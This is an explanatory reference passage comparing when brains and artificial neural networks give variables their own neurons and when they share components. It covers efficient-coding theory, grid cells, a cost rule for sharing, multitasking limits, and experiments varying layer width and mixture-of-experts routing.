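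A missing corner can also come from the way variables change over time. Suppose a network must produce two waves, cos(*t*) and cos(2*t*). Whenever the first is at its minimum of −1, the second is at its maximum of 1, so they never reach their minimums together. Dorrell and colleagues proved that a linear network should use mixed neurons when one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separate neurons when the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, because the waves then come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. Trained networks, including nonlinear ones, behaved as predicted. For other ratios, such as 3 to 2, they have only a partial proof, but the networks they trained used separate neurons.

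### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

The entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, contains specialised neurons such as grid cells and object-vector cells. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of several places that form a hexagonal lattice, and each object-vector cell fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. Two experiments published in 2019 had different results on whether grid cells also carry information about reward. According to Dorrell and colleagues, Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards rewarded places, so the cells responded to both position and reward. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice, but the cells still responded only to position.

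Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to position and reward being dependent in the first experiment but independent in the second. Dorrell and colleagues object that the two were dependent in both, since some places were much more likely than others to contain a reward. The experiments differed in the range of combinations of position and reward that could occur. Boccara's group kept the possible reward locations fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations. Butler's group alternated between fixed rewards and rewards scattered at random, so any combination could occur.

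To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track its position in a 3 × 3 room whose opposite edges joined up, and its displacement from a reward. There are nine possible positions and nine possible displacements. If rewards can be anywhere, all 81 combinations occur. If they can be in only two places, each position allows two displacements, so only 18 combinations occur. The network used separate neurons for position and reward displacement as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards. When every room had fixed rewards, its neurons mixed the two.

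The theory may also explain why grid cells fall into groups called modules, each with its own lattice spacing. The spacings of different modules aren't whole multiples of one another, so, as with the two waves, giving each lattice its own neurons is more efficient.

The account of reward is plausible, but it explains two results that were already known, and the model's room is very simple. A stronger test would record from the same animals while varying how often rewards appear in new places. The exact theory predicts that even a few random rewards should keep the cells specialised. But if the brain ignores very rare combinations, as the network trained with a low penalty on errors did, the cells should become mixed when random rewards fall below some frequency.

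Specialised neurons can also look mixed in recordings. In another simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its neurons represented only one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, neurons for the third would appear to respond to both known ones. This could account for some of the mixed selectivity reported in the entorhinal cortex, though Dorrell and colleagues accept that many of those neurons probably are mixed.

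### Rectified neurons and sparse variables

The proofs assume that each firing rate is a linear function of the variables. Whittington and colleagues left this assumption out of the published version of one theorem, and a later correction shows that the theorem is false without it.

The counterexample has four neurons and two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron fires in proportion to (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 when this is positive, and a second fires in proportion to its size when it is negative. The other two do the same for (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2. Every neuron responds to both variables, and none needs a baseline. Their total squared activity averages 2/3, half of the 4/3 that the best linear code needs with the same total squared output weight.

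Specialised neurons would save just as much energy in this example. Two neurons for positive and negative values of *s*₁, and two for *s*₂, would also cost 2/3, because rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Once the population uses rectified pairs, energy favours neither mixed nor specialised neurons. So for real neurons, which are not linear, the argument that an energy cost favours specialisation depends mostly on the trained networks.

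In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extended the theory to a wider family of problems, some of them nonlinear. They solve for a matrix of inner products between the population's responses to every pair of inputs, rather than for each neuron's activity. In this form the problems are *convex*, meaning that a solution no small change can improve is also the best overall.

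The earlier condition didn't cover variables that reach the network along overlapping directions. For these variables, the penalty on weights favours keeping them aligned in the neurons as well. This can make neurons mix variables they would otherwise separate, or separate variables they would otherwise mix. The condition is again that the data enclose an ellipse, but its shape now depends on the overlap and on *λ*, so here the relative size of the weight penalty can affect whether neurons specialise.

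Another result explains when a variable should get a rectified pair. The retina splits many signals between ON cells, which respond to increases, and OFF cells, which respond to decreases. For a variable *I* that is never negative and is exactly zero some of the time, a single channel is best if

probability that *I* = 0 > (average of *I*)² / average of *I*²

In the toy model of superposition, a feature is active with probability *p* and then takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average is *p*/2 and its average square is *p*/3, so the right-hand side is 3*p*/4. A single channel is best if 1 − *p* is greater than 3*p*/4, which means *p* is below 4/7. Features active on fewer than about 57% of inputs should therefore not have an OFF neuron. This fits the idea that dense signals in the retina use both channels while sparse signals in the cortex use one.

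Here, sparsity determines how many kinds of neuron represent one variable. It doesn't determine how many variables one neuron carries, but it does affect the energy cost of mixing them. Two features that are never negative can share a neuron with no baseline and a rate of *s*₁ + *s*₂. Compared with using two specialised neurons, sharing raises the activity cost by twice the average of *s*₁*s*₂, a product that is zero unless both features are active. For independent features like those in the toy model, the increase is 75% if they are always active, but less than 4% if each is active on 5% of inputs. Specialised neurons still use less energy, but for very sparse features the saving is so small that other pressures could easily matter more.

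### What if variables outnumber neurons?

This theory's results on specialised neurons all assume that there are more neurons than variables. Superposition involves more variables than neurons, which is why sparse, independent features get specialised neurons in this theory but share dimensions in the superposition model.

A network with too few neurons could not meet the requirement of perfect linear recovery, because no linear readout can recover ten independent variables from five firing rates. It would have to tolerate errors or use a nonlinear readout. The central prediction would also fail, because five specialised neurons can carry only five variables. The network would have to drop the rest or let some neurons carry several, even if the data filled every corner. The "what" and "where" networks had 25 neurons for two variables, so they don't show which it would do.

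The proofs would also need replacing. The original argument relies on splitting a mixed neuron into specialised ones to lower the cost, but this may not be possible in a population with no spare neurons. Limiting the number of neurons also makes the problem non-convex, so a solution that no small change can improve may no longer be the best.

The baseline calculation would still hold for any single neuron. Variables that are never at their minimum together would take less energy to combine than variables that sometimes are, so energy might influence which variables share a neuron when there are too few neurons for each variable to have its own. This is only a guess from the two-variable case, since sharing would also cause interference, which the theory rules out by requiring perfect recovery.

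In their 2026 paper, Dorrell and colleagues leave the general problem with a limited number of neurons to future work. They suggest replacing the limit with one on the sum of the singular values of their matrix, which would keep the problem convex. They solve a version that allows errors in recovery, but it still requires more neurons than variables. The toy models of superposition cover a shortage of neurons, but they don't penalize activity and they allow negative activations. Neither approach therefore covers a network short of both neurons and energy.

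It is hard to know which case applies to a given part of the brain. An experimenter can count the variables in a simple task, but the animal's neurons may represent many others at the same time.

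## Can one cost rule predict when each system shares components?

A crude calculation can weigh the upkeep of an extra component against the interference from sharing one, for both brains and networks. Neither the theory of specialised neurons nor the toy models of superposition show how to do this. The calculation is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result. It is much cruder than the theory or the models and ignores a lot, including the range condition on when variables should share a neuron.

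### The rule

Suppose that a system needs each of two functions on a fraction *p* of occasions, independently. It can give each function its own component, which might be a neuron, a circuit or a dimension of a layer, or let both use the same one. The choice depends on three costs, all in the same units:

- *c* is the upkeep of a second component on each occasion, used or not.
- *L* is the loss from a collision, which happens when the system needs both functions at once and they share a component.
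- *w* is the cost on each occasion of the extra wire needed to reach a shared component.

Sharing saves *c*. It costs *w*, plus *L* on the fraction *p*² of occasions when the system needs both functions. So sharing pays when

*c* > *p*²*L* + *w*

If *L* = 1, *p* = 0.05 and *w* = 0, the threshold is 0.0025, so sharing is worthwhile as long as the upkeep is more than 1/400 of the loss from one collision.

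If the functions are not independent, the probability of needing both replaces *p*². With the same numbers, the threshold depends heavily on how often they coincide:

| How the two functions occur | Occasions that need both | Sharing pays if upkeep is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never together | 0% | 0 |
| Independently | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| With a correlation of 0.1 | 0.725% | 0.00725 |
| Always together | 5% | 0.05 |

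The rule also extends to *n* independent functions that share one component, if every pair can collide and the losses add up. The cost per function is then

(*c* + (*n* − 1)*w*)/*n* + (*n* − 1)*p*²*L*/2

This is lowest when *n* is close to √(2(*c* − *w*)/*L*)/*p*. With an upkeep of 0.01 and no wire, about three functions should share a component if *p* is 0.05, and about 14 if *p* is 0.01. The best number quadruples if the functions become four times rarer, but only doubles if upkeep quadruples.

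Activity cancels out of the rule if a function takes the same amount of activity in a shared component as in its own, but sharing can take more. In Attwell and Laughlin's example of signalling 100 conditions, the code with 15 neurons needed two active neurons for each condition, whereas the code with 100 needed one. This extra activity belongs on the right-hand side of the rule, with *w*.

### What upkeep means in each system

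In a layer of fixed width, *c* is the shadow price of a dimension, the amount by which one more dimension would lower the loss. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, a collision adds 1/3 to the loss on average. If the network has dropped another equally important feature, a free dimension would let it store that feature and reduce the loss by *p*/3. Sharing therefore lowers the loss when this saving exceeds the expected loss from collisions, *p*²/3, which is the same condition as before. If every feature already has its own dimension, another would not lower the loss, so *c* is zero and sharing has no benefit.

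The value of a dimension therefore depends on the features. As features become rarer, this value falls in proportion to *p*, but the loss from collisions falls in proportion to *p*², so sharing becomes more attractive.

In a brain, *c* is the upkeep of a mostly silent neuron, which depends on the cell's size and membrane, not on what the cell represents. By the estimates given earlier, a spare circuit of 100 million idle cortical neurons would use roughly 0.6 to 1.4 kilocalories a day. If a person needs two functions independently, each 5% of the time, both are needed at once for an average of 3.6 minutes a day. Ignoring wiring, sharing a circuit would be worthwhile if interference during those minutes did less harm than using the extra energy. That is plausible if the interference causes a brief hesitation, but not if it makes the person miss a predator. Nobody has measured *L* in units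 of energy, so the rule can't yet predict particular cases in a brain.

### Sharing between functions that rarely coincide

Whatever the other costs, the rule favours sharing between functions that the system seldom needs together. Researchers can test this directly in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained some networks on *anticorrelated* features, only one of which could be active at a time, and others on *correlated* features, which were always active or inactive together. The networks tended to make anticorrelated features interfere, usually by pointing them in opposite directions, and to keep correlated features at right angles.

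In one experiment, networks represented six features in three dimensions. The features were divided into two sets of three, and those in the same set always occurred together. The networks often arranged the features in three opposite pairs, each with one feature from each set. Features in the same set were at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. Only features from different sets shared a dimension, and these coincided only by chance.

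The rule fails when a layer is too narrow to keep correlated features apart. In such layers, the networks placed these features close together, so that they reinforced each other instead of cancelling out. When the layer was narrower still, a network merged two correlated features *a* and *b* into the single direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 and no longer represented the difference between them. The rule doesn't predict this because it counts all interference as equally harmful. Sharing a component may do little damage if two functions need much the same thing from it.

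The evidence for brains is more indirect. Anderson's point that animals seldom face all their problems at once is a reason to expect reuse, but it doesn't measure how often particular tasks coincide. His finding that a typical region serves many kinds of task doesn't test the prediction either. Testing it would require comparing pairs of tasks to see whether those that people often perform together share fewer circuits.

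### When the two systems should differ

The same *p* can lead to sharing in a network and separation in a brain. If silent neurons cost almost nothing, *c* is close to zero and even a small risk of collision favours separate components. If wiring costs more than upkeep, separate components are better even for functions that never coincide. An ordinary network layer has no wiring cost and a fixed width, so neither reason for separation applies.

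Scarcity can also have different effects. Suppose food becomes scarce and each unit of energy is worth *k* times as much to an animal. Upkeep and wire both use energy, so the condition for sharing becomes

*k*(*c* − *w*) > *p*²*L*

If *p*²*L* is 0.0025, *c* is 0.004 and *w* is 0.003, sharing becomes worthwhile once energy is worth 2.5 times as much. If the values of *c* and *w* are swapped, sharing is never worthwhile, however scarce energy becomes. A shortage of width raises only *c*, so in this model it can only favour sharing. The test proposed at the start, whether tightening a resource increases sharing, is therefore fair for width, but fair for energy only where upkeep uses more energy than the extra wire.

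### Why people struggle to do two tasks at once

The psychologists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have studied the trade-off between sharing and collisions in most detail, though they give a different reason for sharing. They began with the fact that people can walk and talk at once but can't do two sums in their heads at once. Psychologists have often explained this by a central mechanism that handles one demanding task at a time, like the processor of an early computer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Cohen objects that this seems an odd limit for a brain with "thirty billion cores". (The article places all 30 billion neurons in the prefrontal cortex, although Lennie's figure for the entire cortex is 19 billion. The objection doesn't depend on the exact number.)

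Musslick, Saxe and colleagues argue in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* that the limit on multitasking comes from representations that tasks share. On this view, people do one demanding task at a time because their control mechanisms prevent the tasks from interfering with each other, not because those mechanisms have run out of capacity.

In an experiment by Shaffer (1975), people could, with some practice, repeat spoken words aloud while typing words they saw. But they found it virtually impossible to type spoken words while reading other words aloud, even after a lot of practice. Both combinations use the ears, eyes, voice and hands. But typing a spoken word and reading a written one aloud each require both the sound and the spelling of a word, so these two tasks compete for the same representations.

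The group's basic model is a small network that receives colour words in coloured ink. Its four tasks are to name the ink colour, read the word, press a key for the colour and press a key for the word. In the shared arrangement, one group of hidden units represents colours and another represents words, and both connect to the outputs for speech and key presses. The simplest version needs four hidden units and eight connections to the outputs. In the separate arrangement, each task has its own hidden units, which takes eight units and sixteen connections.

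Suppose the network has to name the ink colour aloud and press a key for the word. In the shared arrangement, the word units must be active for the key press, but they also connect to the speech units because a third task, reading aloud, uses them. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the speech units receive both "red" and "green". The two tasks therefore interfere with each other even though they have no units in common. With separate hidden units, this doesn't happen.

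The cost rule leaves out indirect collisions like this, which make sharing more harmful when there are many tasks. Musslick and colleagues describe simulations by Feng and colleagues (2014) of networks with 10 to 1,000 pathways, in which overlapping pathways conflicted 75% of the time. When each pathway overlapped with 20% of the others, one of the two models performed best with fewer than 14 pathways active at once, regardless of network size.

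*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result. It treats each task as a link between an input and an output, and shows that the more links each input or output has, the fewer tasks the network is guaranteed to be able to perform at once. This holds for any architecture, although networks with random-like connections can still do well. Extra neurons therefore don't help much unless the network uses them to separate tasks.

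### Faster learning as the reason to share

Musslick and colleagues mention that sharing, though restrictive, saves units, but they think the need to save them "may not be a strong constraint" given how many neurons the brain has. They put more weight on learning as a reason for brains to share. When tasks share hidden units, practice on one also trains part of what the others need.

For a simplified network with linear units, they derived a formula for the number of training rounds, *t*:

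*t*² ∝ *kQ*/*M*

Here *M* is the number of tasks that use the same kind of stimulus, *Q* is the number of tasks the network can perform at once, and *k* depends on the learning rate and the difficulty of the tasks. If *M* and *k* stay the same, a network that can perform four tasks at once, each with a different kind of stimulus, takes twice as long to train as one that can perform only one at a time.

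Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. In one set of simulations, networks with 100 hidden units learned nine tasks. As the tasks' relevant inputs overlapped more, their representations became more similar, and the networks learned faster but became worse at performing two tasks at once. Biasing the starting weights towards sharing clearly sped up learning only when the tasks used exactly the same inputs. So learning speed is a good reason for closely related tasks to share representations, but not for unrelated ones.

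Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, found the same pattern in deeper networks. Their simulated drone received a camera image and a GPS location, and reported either the kind of object or its position in the image. The more hidden units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more errors it made when doing two tasks at once. Some errors remained even when the tasks shared no hidden units.

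Ravi and colleagues point out that an engineer could avoid the problem by running several copies of the trained network, but memory and computation would grow with the number of tasks. This is the cost rule's choice between adding a second component and accepting collisions.

### How much delay is faster learning worth?

In *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) calculated when faster learning outweighs the collisions. On each trial, an agent has to perform *a* tasks and earns one unit of reward for each success. It can perform them all at once if it uses separate representations. Shared representations are faster to learn, but the agent then has to perform the tasks one at a time, losing *C* on the second task, 2*C* on the third and so on.

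Let *B* be the total success on a single task that the agent expects with shared representations, and *T* the same total with separate ones. Both totals may give less weight to later trials. Sharing is better if *C* is below

2 × average(*a*) × (1 − *T*/*B*) / average(*a*(*a* − 1))

In the main example, 70% of trials have one task, 10% have two, 10% have three and 10% have four. If separate representations take twice as long to learn and the agent discounts the future mildly, sharing is better until each delay reduces a task's reward by a threshold of about 0.75, or three quarters. For an agent that valued all trials equally, the threshold would be about 0.4, because it would gain more from separate representations, whose benefits come later. If every trial had four tasks, the discounting agent's threshold would fall to about 0.31.

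The formula is closely related to the cost rule. For two tasks that the agent needs independently with probability *p*, it reduces to

*p*²*C* < 2*p*(1 − *T*/*B*)

The left-hand side is the expected loss from collisions, with *C* in place of *L*. The right-hand side is the reward the agent would lose by learning more slowly, which takes the place of upkeep in the cost rule. A system could therefore follow the same pattern, sharing components between tasks that rarely coincide, even if extra components were free.

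Sagiv and colleagues assumed the shapes of the learning curves instead of training a network. Ravi and colleagues gave a similar choice to an agent that had to train a network without information about the penalty for delay. When the penalty was small, the agent trained on one task at a time, and it moved towards practising tasks together as the penalty increased.

Learning time is scarce too, so this could still count as an explanation by scarcity. Brains and artificial networks both have limited time and experience to learn from, so learning time is a closer match between them than energy in brains and width in networks. But scarce learning time explains sharing between tasks with similar inputs, which is more like neural reuse than superposition. In superposition, unrelated features such as Korean text and academic citations can share components, even though learning one helps little with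 learning the other.

### Does practice at multitasking separate tasks?

If collisions limit sharing, training a system to perform tasks at the same time should separate their representations. Musslick and colleagues tested this in networks with three kinds of stimulus and three kinds of response. After training on one task at a time, tasks that used the same stimulus had nearly identical representations, with an average correlation of 0.77. When 80% of training consisted of three tasks at once, with stimuli that required conflicting responses, the correlation fell to 0.34. When the stimuli required the same response, the correlation was still 0.74.

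This is good evidence for the common prediction, because the number of hidden units was the same throughout and only the demand for simultaneous performance and the harm from collisions changed. As the cost rule implies, frequent coincidence made little difference when it did no harm.

Garner and Dux (2015), whose work Musslick and colleagues review, found something similar in people. They trained one group on two tasks and another on an unrelated visual search. In fMRI scans, brain activity for the two tasks became more distinct in the group that practised them. Because that group practised the tasks separately as well as together, the study can't show that performing them together caused the separation.

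Musslick and colleagues also showed 21 people colour words in coloured ink, each in one of four screen positions. Participants could name the ink colour while pressing a key for the word's position, and got both answers right on 72% to 86% of trials. When they had to press a key for the word itself instead, they got both right on 28% to 33% of trials if the word matched its ink, and on about 10% if it didn't. The paper's text and results table give slightly different figures. The model predicts this result if people learn the new key presses using their existing representations of words, which also connect to speech.

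Time pressure could explain part of the difference. Each stimulus stayed on the screen for 0.85 seconds. Pressing a key for the position took about 0.5 seconds on its own, while pressing one for the word took over 0.7, so the word task left less time to do another task before or after it. The effect of mismatched ink is stronger evidence for a shared representation, because people were about equally accurate at the word task alone whether or not the ink matched.

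Musslick and Cohen apply the same reasoning to vision in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*. If the same neurons represent the colour of every object, a person who sees a red car and a grey house may not be able to tell which is red. Attending to one object at a time avoids the confusion. The brain seems to have separate representations for very familiar combinations, such as the features of a friend's face.

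### When only active units cost anything

An ordinary network layer is *dense*, meaning the computer calculates every unit for every input, even if the result is zero. A unit that responds to one rare feature therefore takes as much arithmetic as a unit that responds to many. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is why superposition is so useful, and that superposition should weaken in a network that computes only its active units.

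Suppose ten features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently. In a dense layer, giving each feature its own unit takes ten times as much arithmetic as putting all ten in one unit. If only active units require arithmetic, the ten separate units together need as much as one unit running on 10% of inputs. A shared unit runs whenever at least one feature is active, which happens on 9.6% of inputs. Sharing then saves about 4% of the arithmetic instead of 90%, and only on inputs where two or more features are active. In the cost rule, *c* has fallen to zero, so separate units are better.

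Elhage and colleagues support the argument with preliminary comparisons of how much each arrangement lowers the loss for a given amount of activity. Superposition did not seem to be the best arrangement by this measure, though it came close to matching separate dimensions in the limit. They also call it too optimistic to assume that only active units use resources, since a computer still has to store the weights of inactive units and work out which units to run.

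*Mixture-of-experts* models save some computation by dividing units into blocks, called experts, and running only a few blocks on each input. For example, a block for German text need not run on French text. The saving is limited because a whole block has to run even if the input needs only one of its units. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in such models, and later experiments examine this prediction.

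Elhage and colleagues report that, in a toy model of fixed width, adding a penalty on the sum of absolute activations to the loss removes superposition but worsens the model's performance. The model has no spare units for separating the features, so it drops the less important ones.

Brains fall between a dense layer, where an idle unit uses as much energy as an average one, and an ideal machine, where an idle unit uses none. On the earlier estimates, an idle cortical neuron uses about 40% as much energy as an average one by the rodent budget, and 85% by Lennie's figures for humans. If Lennie's figures are right, the human cortex is closer to a dense layer than its sparse activity suggests, and would gain more from sharing than a machine that can switch off unused parts.

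The table lists the effect of each cost when the others stay the same.

| Resource | Do brains pay for it? | Do artificial networks pay for it? | Effect on sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Yes, for spikes and synaptic currents | Not in a dense layer; partly in mixture-of-experts models, by the block | Little effect if a function takes the same activity either way; discourages sharing if a shared code needs more active units |
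| Upkeep | Yes, for resting potentials and cell maintenance | Yes, in memory, and in a dense layer also in arithmetic for inactive units | Encourages sharing |
| Wire | Yes, in material, space, energy and delay | No, unless a researcher adds a penalty on distance | Usually discourages sharing between distant functions; can encourage it if long connections already exist |
| Width | Partly: space and energy limit the number of neurons, but evolution can change it | Yes, because a designer fixes it before training | Encourages sharing if features are sparse enough; otherwise the network drops some of them |

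## What happens to sharing when the resource is varied?

The prediction that scarcer resources lead to more sharing has been tested far more thoroughly in artificial networks than in brains. The brain experiments mostly vary something other than the number of neurons.

### Changing the width of a layer

The most direct test repeats the toy model of superposition at many widths. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on each input, and counted how many got a direction of appreciable length. The networks always represented more features than they had dimensions. The narrowest layers dropped some features completely, although those features were no different from the rest in the data. As the layers got wider, the networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all 10,000.

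The number of features per dimension peaked near this critical width. Below it, the network lost features faster than dimensions as the layer narrowed, so each remaining dimension held fewer features. Above it, the network already represented all 10,000 features, so extra width spread them over more dimensions.

Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any layer width, while representing it adds a loss from interference that shrinks as the layer widens. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two losses become comparable at a critical width proportional to *E* log(*d*/*E*), where *d* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active. For their data, this width is about 265 multiplied by a constant that depends on the feature values. Narrowing the layer therefore increases sharing only down to the critical width, below which the network mostly drops features.

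Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied width to test whether superposition makes networks easy to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. Their toy network had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence for it, and all the information passed through a layer whose width they controlled. When the layer was narrower than the number of classes, the class directions overlapped, and attacks exploited the overlaps. When the width equalled the number of classes, the directions were at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

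They then put a similar bottleneck into image classifiers, just before the output, and measured the average overlap between class directions (the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them). Random directions also overlap less in a wider bottleneck, because it has more dimensions, so the table includes their overlap for comparison, calculated from a standard formula and not taken from the paper.

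| Image set | Width of bottleneck | Measured overlap | Overlap of random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| | 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| | 5 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| | 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| | 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| | 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With ten classes, the trained networks clearly used the extra dimensions to separate the classes. With a hundred, most of the fall in overlap would also occur with random directions. The directions did not become exactly orthogonal in either case, even with one dimension per class. For ten classes, the layer may still have been wide enough, because ten directions that point as far from one another as possible have a cosine of −1/9 between each pair (0.11 in absolute value), almost exactly what the classifiers reached. Some of the remaining overlap also seems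 to reflect similarity between classes, since "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to other classes.

Improved accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain why overlap fell as the bottleneck widened. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59% to 89% with one architecture, but Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in overlap with another whose accuracy depended much less on the bottleneck.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures how much the information about an individual item overlaps with the information about the item's class in networks trained on artificial languages, and compares this overlap directly with chance. With ReLU units, overlap was below chance in wide layers and rose above it as the layers narrowed. With linear units, it stayed well below chance at every width. We would expect this from the toy models, because overlap is useful only if a nonlinear readout can remove the interference.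 Narrow networks also varied much more between training runs, so a comparison that trains only one network at each width could easily mislead. Two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in the measured item effect at width 8, compared with 0.16 at width 32.

### Width that a network doesn't use

Training can limit a network to fewer dimensions than its designer provided, creating a shortage even in a layer with plenty of room. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with no bottleneck and 384 dimensions for ten classes, and varied only weight decay, the setting that shrinks weights during training. They counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the layer's activity. The number fell from 29 with the weakest weight decay to six with the strongest, fewer than the number of classes. At that setting, attacks on the network followed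 the pattern of overlaps much as they did with a real bottleneck.

The opposite also happens: a layer can be too narrow and still not superpose anything. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and worked out each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

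*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as four, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, *F*, by the number of neurons measures superposition. A value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could keep separate.

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence. A compiler had written the weights of some of these directly from a program, and the compiled model that reversed sequences used 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As the researchers compressed the layer, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped rising. After that, the layer lost one feature for each dimension removed, and eventually the network failed at its task. They think this happened because these tasks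 need most of their features on every input, so sharing would cause constant interference. Elhage and colleagues also saw no sharing in the toy model when features were always active.

Another set of experiments varied width and task difficulty together and measured how the effective number of features changed under *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to classify altered images correctly. The number grew, sometimes doubling, in networks with 512 hidden units or with only two classes to tell apart. In networks with eight units or with ten classes, it mostly shrank, by up to 60%. Wider versions of a deep image classifier also gained more features than narrower ones. If superposition were a weakness that attackers exploit, the training should have reduced it in every network.

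The number of neurons stays fixed during adversarial training, so a network that gains features also has more features per neuron. By this measure, sharing increased in networks with spare capacity and decreased in those with little. Adversarial training changed the demands on the network, not its supply of neurons, so this result doesn't refute the scarcity account. It also fits the toy model result that a network under enough pressure drops features instead of packing them more tightly. The feature count also depends on how the sparse autoencoder is set up, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as an absolute number.

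### More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening an ordinary layer adds weights as well as neurons, so either could be the reason sharing falls. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons without adding weights. Their simplest network had to evaluate a logical formula with eight clauses, each with four inputs of its own. A clause is true if all four of its inputs are on, and the formula is true if any clause is true.

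The network began with eight neurons and reached 78.7% accuracy. Only four of the eight clauses had a clear pattern of weights, and the rest were blurred together. The researchers then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves, removing a few of the smallest weights elsewhere so that the total number of nonzero weights stayed the same. After more training, accuracy was 99.4% when they had kept each clause's inputs together and 88.7% when they had divided the inputs at random.

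Random splitting helps because it makes it less likely that one neuron receives all eight inputs of two four-input clauses, which is when the clauses interfere most. In the original network, all eight neurons receive all eight inputs. After a random split, each of the 16 half-neurons has about a 1 in 256 chance of doing so, so the expected number falls from eight to 1/16. In general, splitting each neuron into *α* parts reduces such collisions by a factor of about *α*^(2*k* − 1) for clauses with *k* inputs. Random splitting may have done worse than informed splitting because it also separates the inputs of individual clauses. When eight neurons are split into equal halves at random, about 40% of clauses have no half-neuron that receives all four of their inputs.

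Kong and colleagues also measured sharing directly. After the split, the total feature capacity of the clauses rose and the weights of different neurons became less alike. Both changes were associated with higher accuracy. The gains were largest when the network had few neurons relative to its number of clauses. The method also improved image classifiers, especially narrow ones. In one comparison, an ordinary network needed at least 1.2 times as many weights to match one whose neurons had been split four ways.

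Extra neurons were not enough by themselves. A network with the same numbers of neurons and weights, but with halves that could receive the same inputs, generally did worse. The benefit seems to come from giving each neuron fewer inputs, which the extra neurons make possible without losing any connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports similar evidence from language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The smallest set of connections able to perform a simple task was about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its performance and its interpretability.

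A shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason for the blurring in the logical task, even though adding neurons removed it. The first network had eight neurons for eight clauses, enough for each clause to have its own, but training didn't produce that arrangement.

### Running only some of the experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a test of Elhage and colleagues' prediction that superposition should weaken when a network computes only the parts it needs. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built toy versions in which each expert has its own small hidden layer and a component called a router selects which experts to run for each input. One set of models had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, arranged as a single dense layer, four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, or twenty with one.

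The dense toy model represented the most features per dimension. The models with experts had less superposition, staying closer to one feature per dimension, and adding experts lowered the ratio further. They also had higher loss than the dense model at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

The experiment varied the number of experts, while the share that run hardly changed (a quarter, a fifth and a quarter in the three models), though the result is often read as being about that share. The measure also has a problem. Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert by the probability that the router uses it, which they equate with its average weight in the output, and then divide by the number of experts that run at once. The probabilities add up to that number, but the output weights add up to 1. If they used the output weights, the division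 alone would lower the figures for the models that run two or five experts at once. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model, which runs one expert at a time, isn't affected.

A second experiment varied the share of units running at once. The researchers kept one expert running at a time but increased the total number of experts from one to two or three, and features became less superposed. But each added expert had as many dimensions as the first, so the model's total width doubled or tripled. The smaller share of running units, as predicted, or the greater width could explain the result equally well.

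The best evidence so far from large language models comes from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). *The Expert Strikes Back* compared 12 existing models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code. It tested how well a simple classifier could detect each concept from a single neuron, from two, and so on up to 64. If the classifier does nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, the model has something close to a specialised neuron for that concept.

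Single neurons in the mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well as larger groups. In the dense models they did much worse, and performance recovered only as the researchers added neurons. The difference was bigger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. Total size doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion at a time, had cleaner neurons than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

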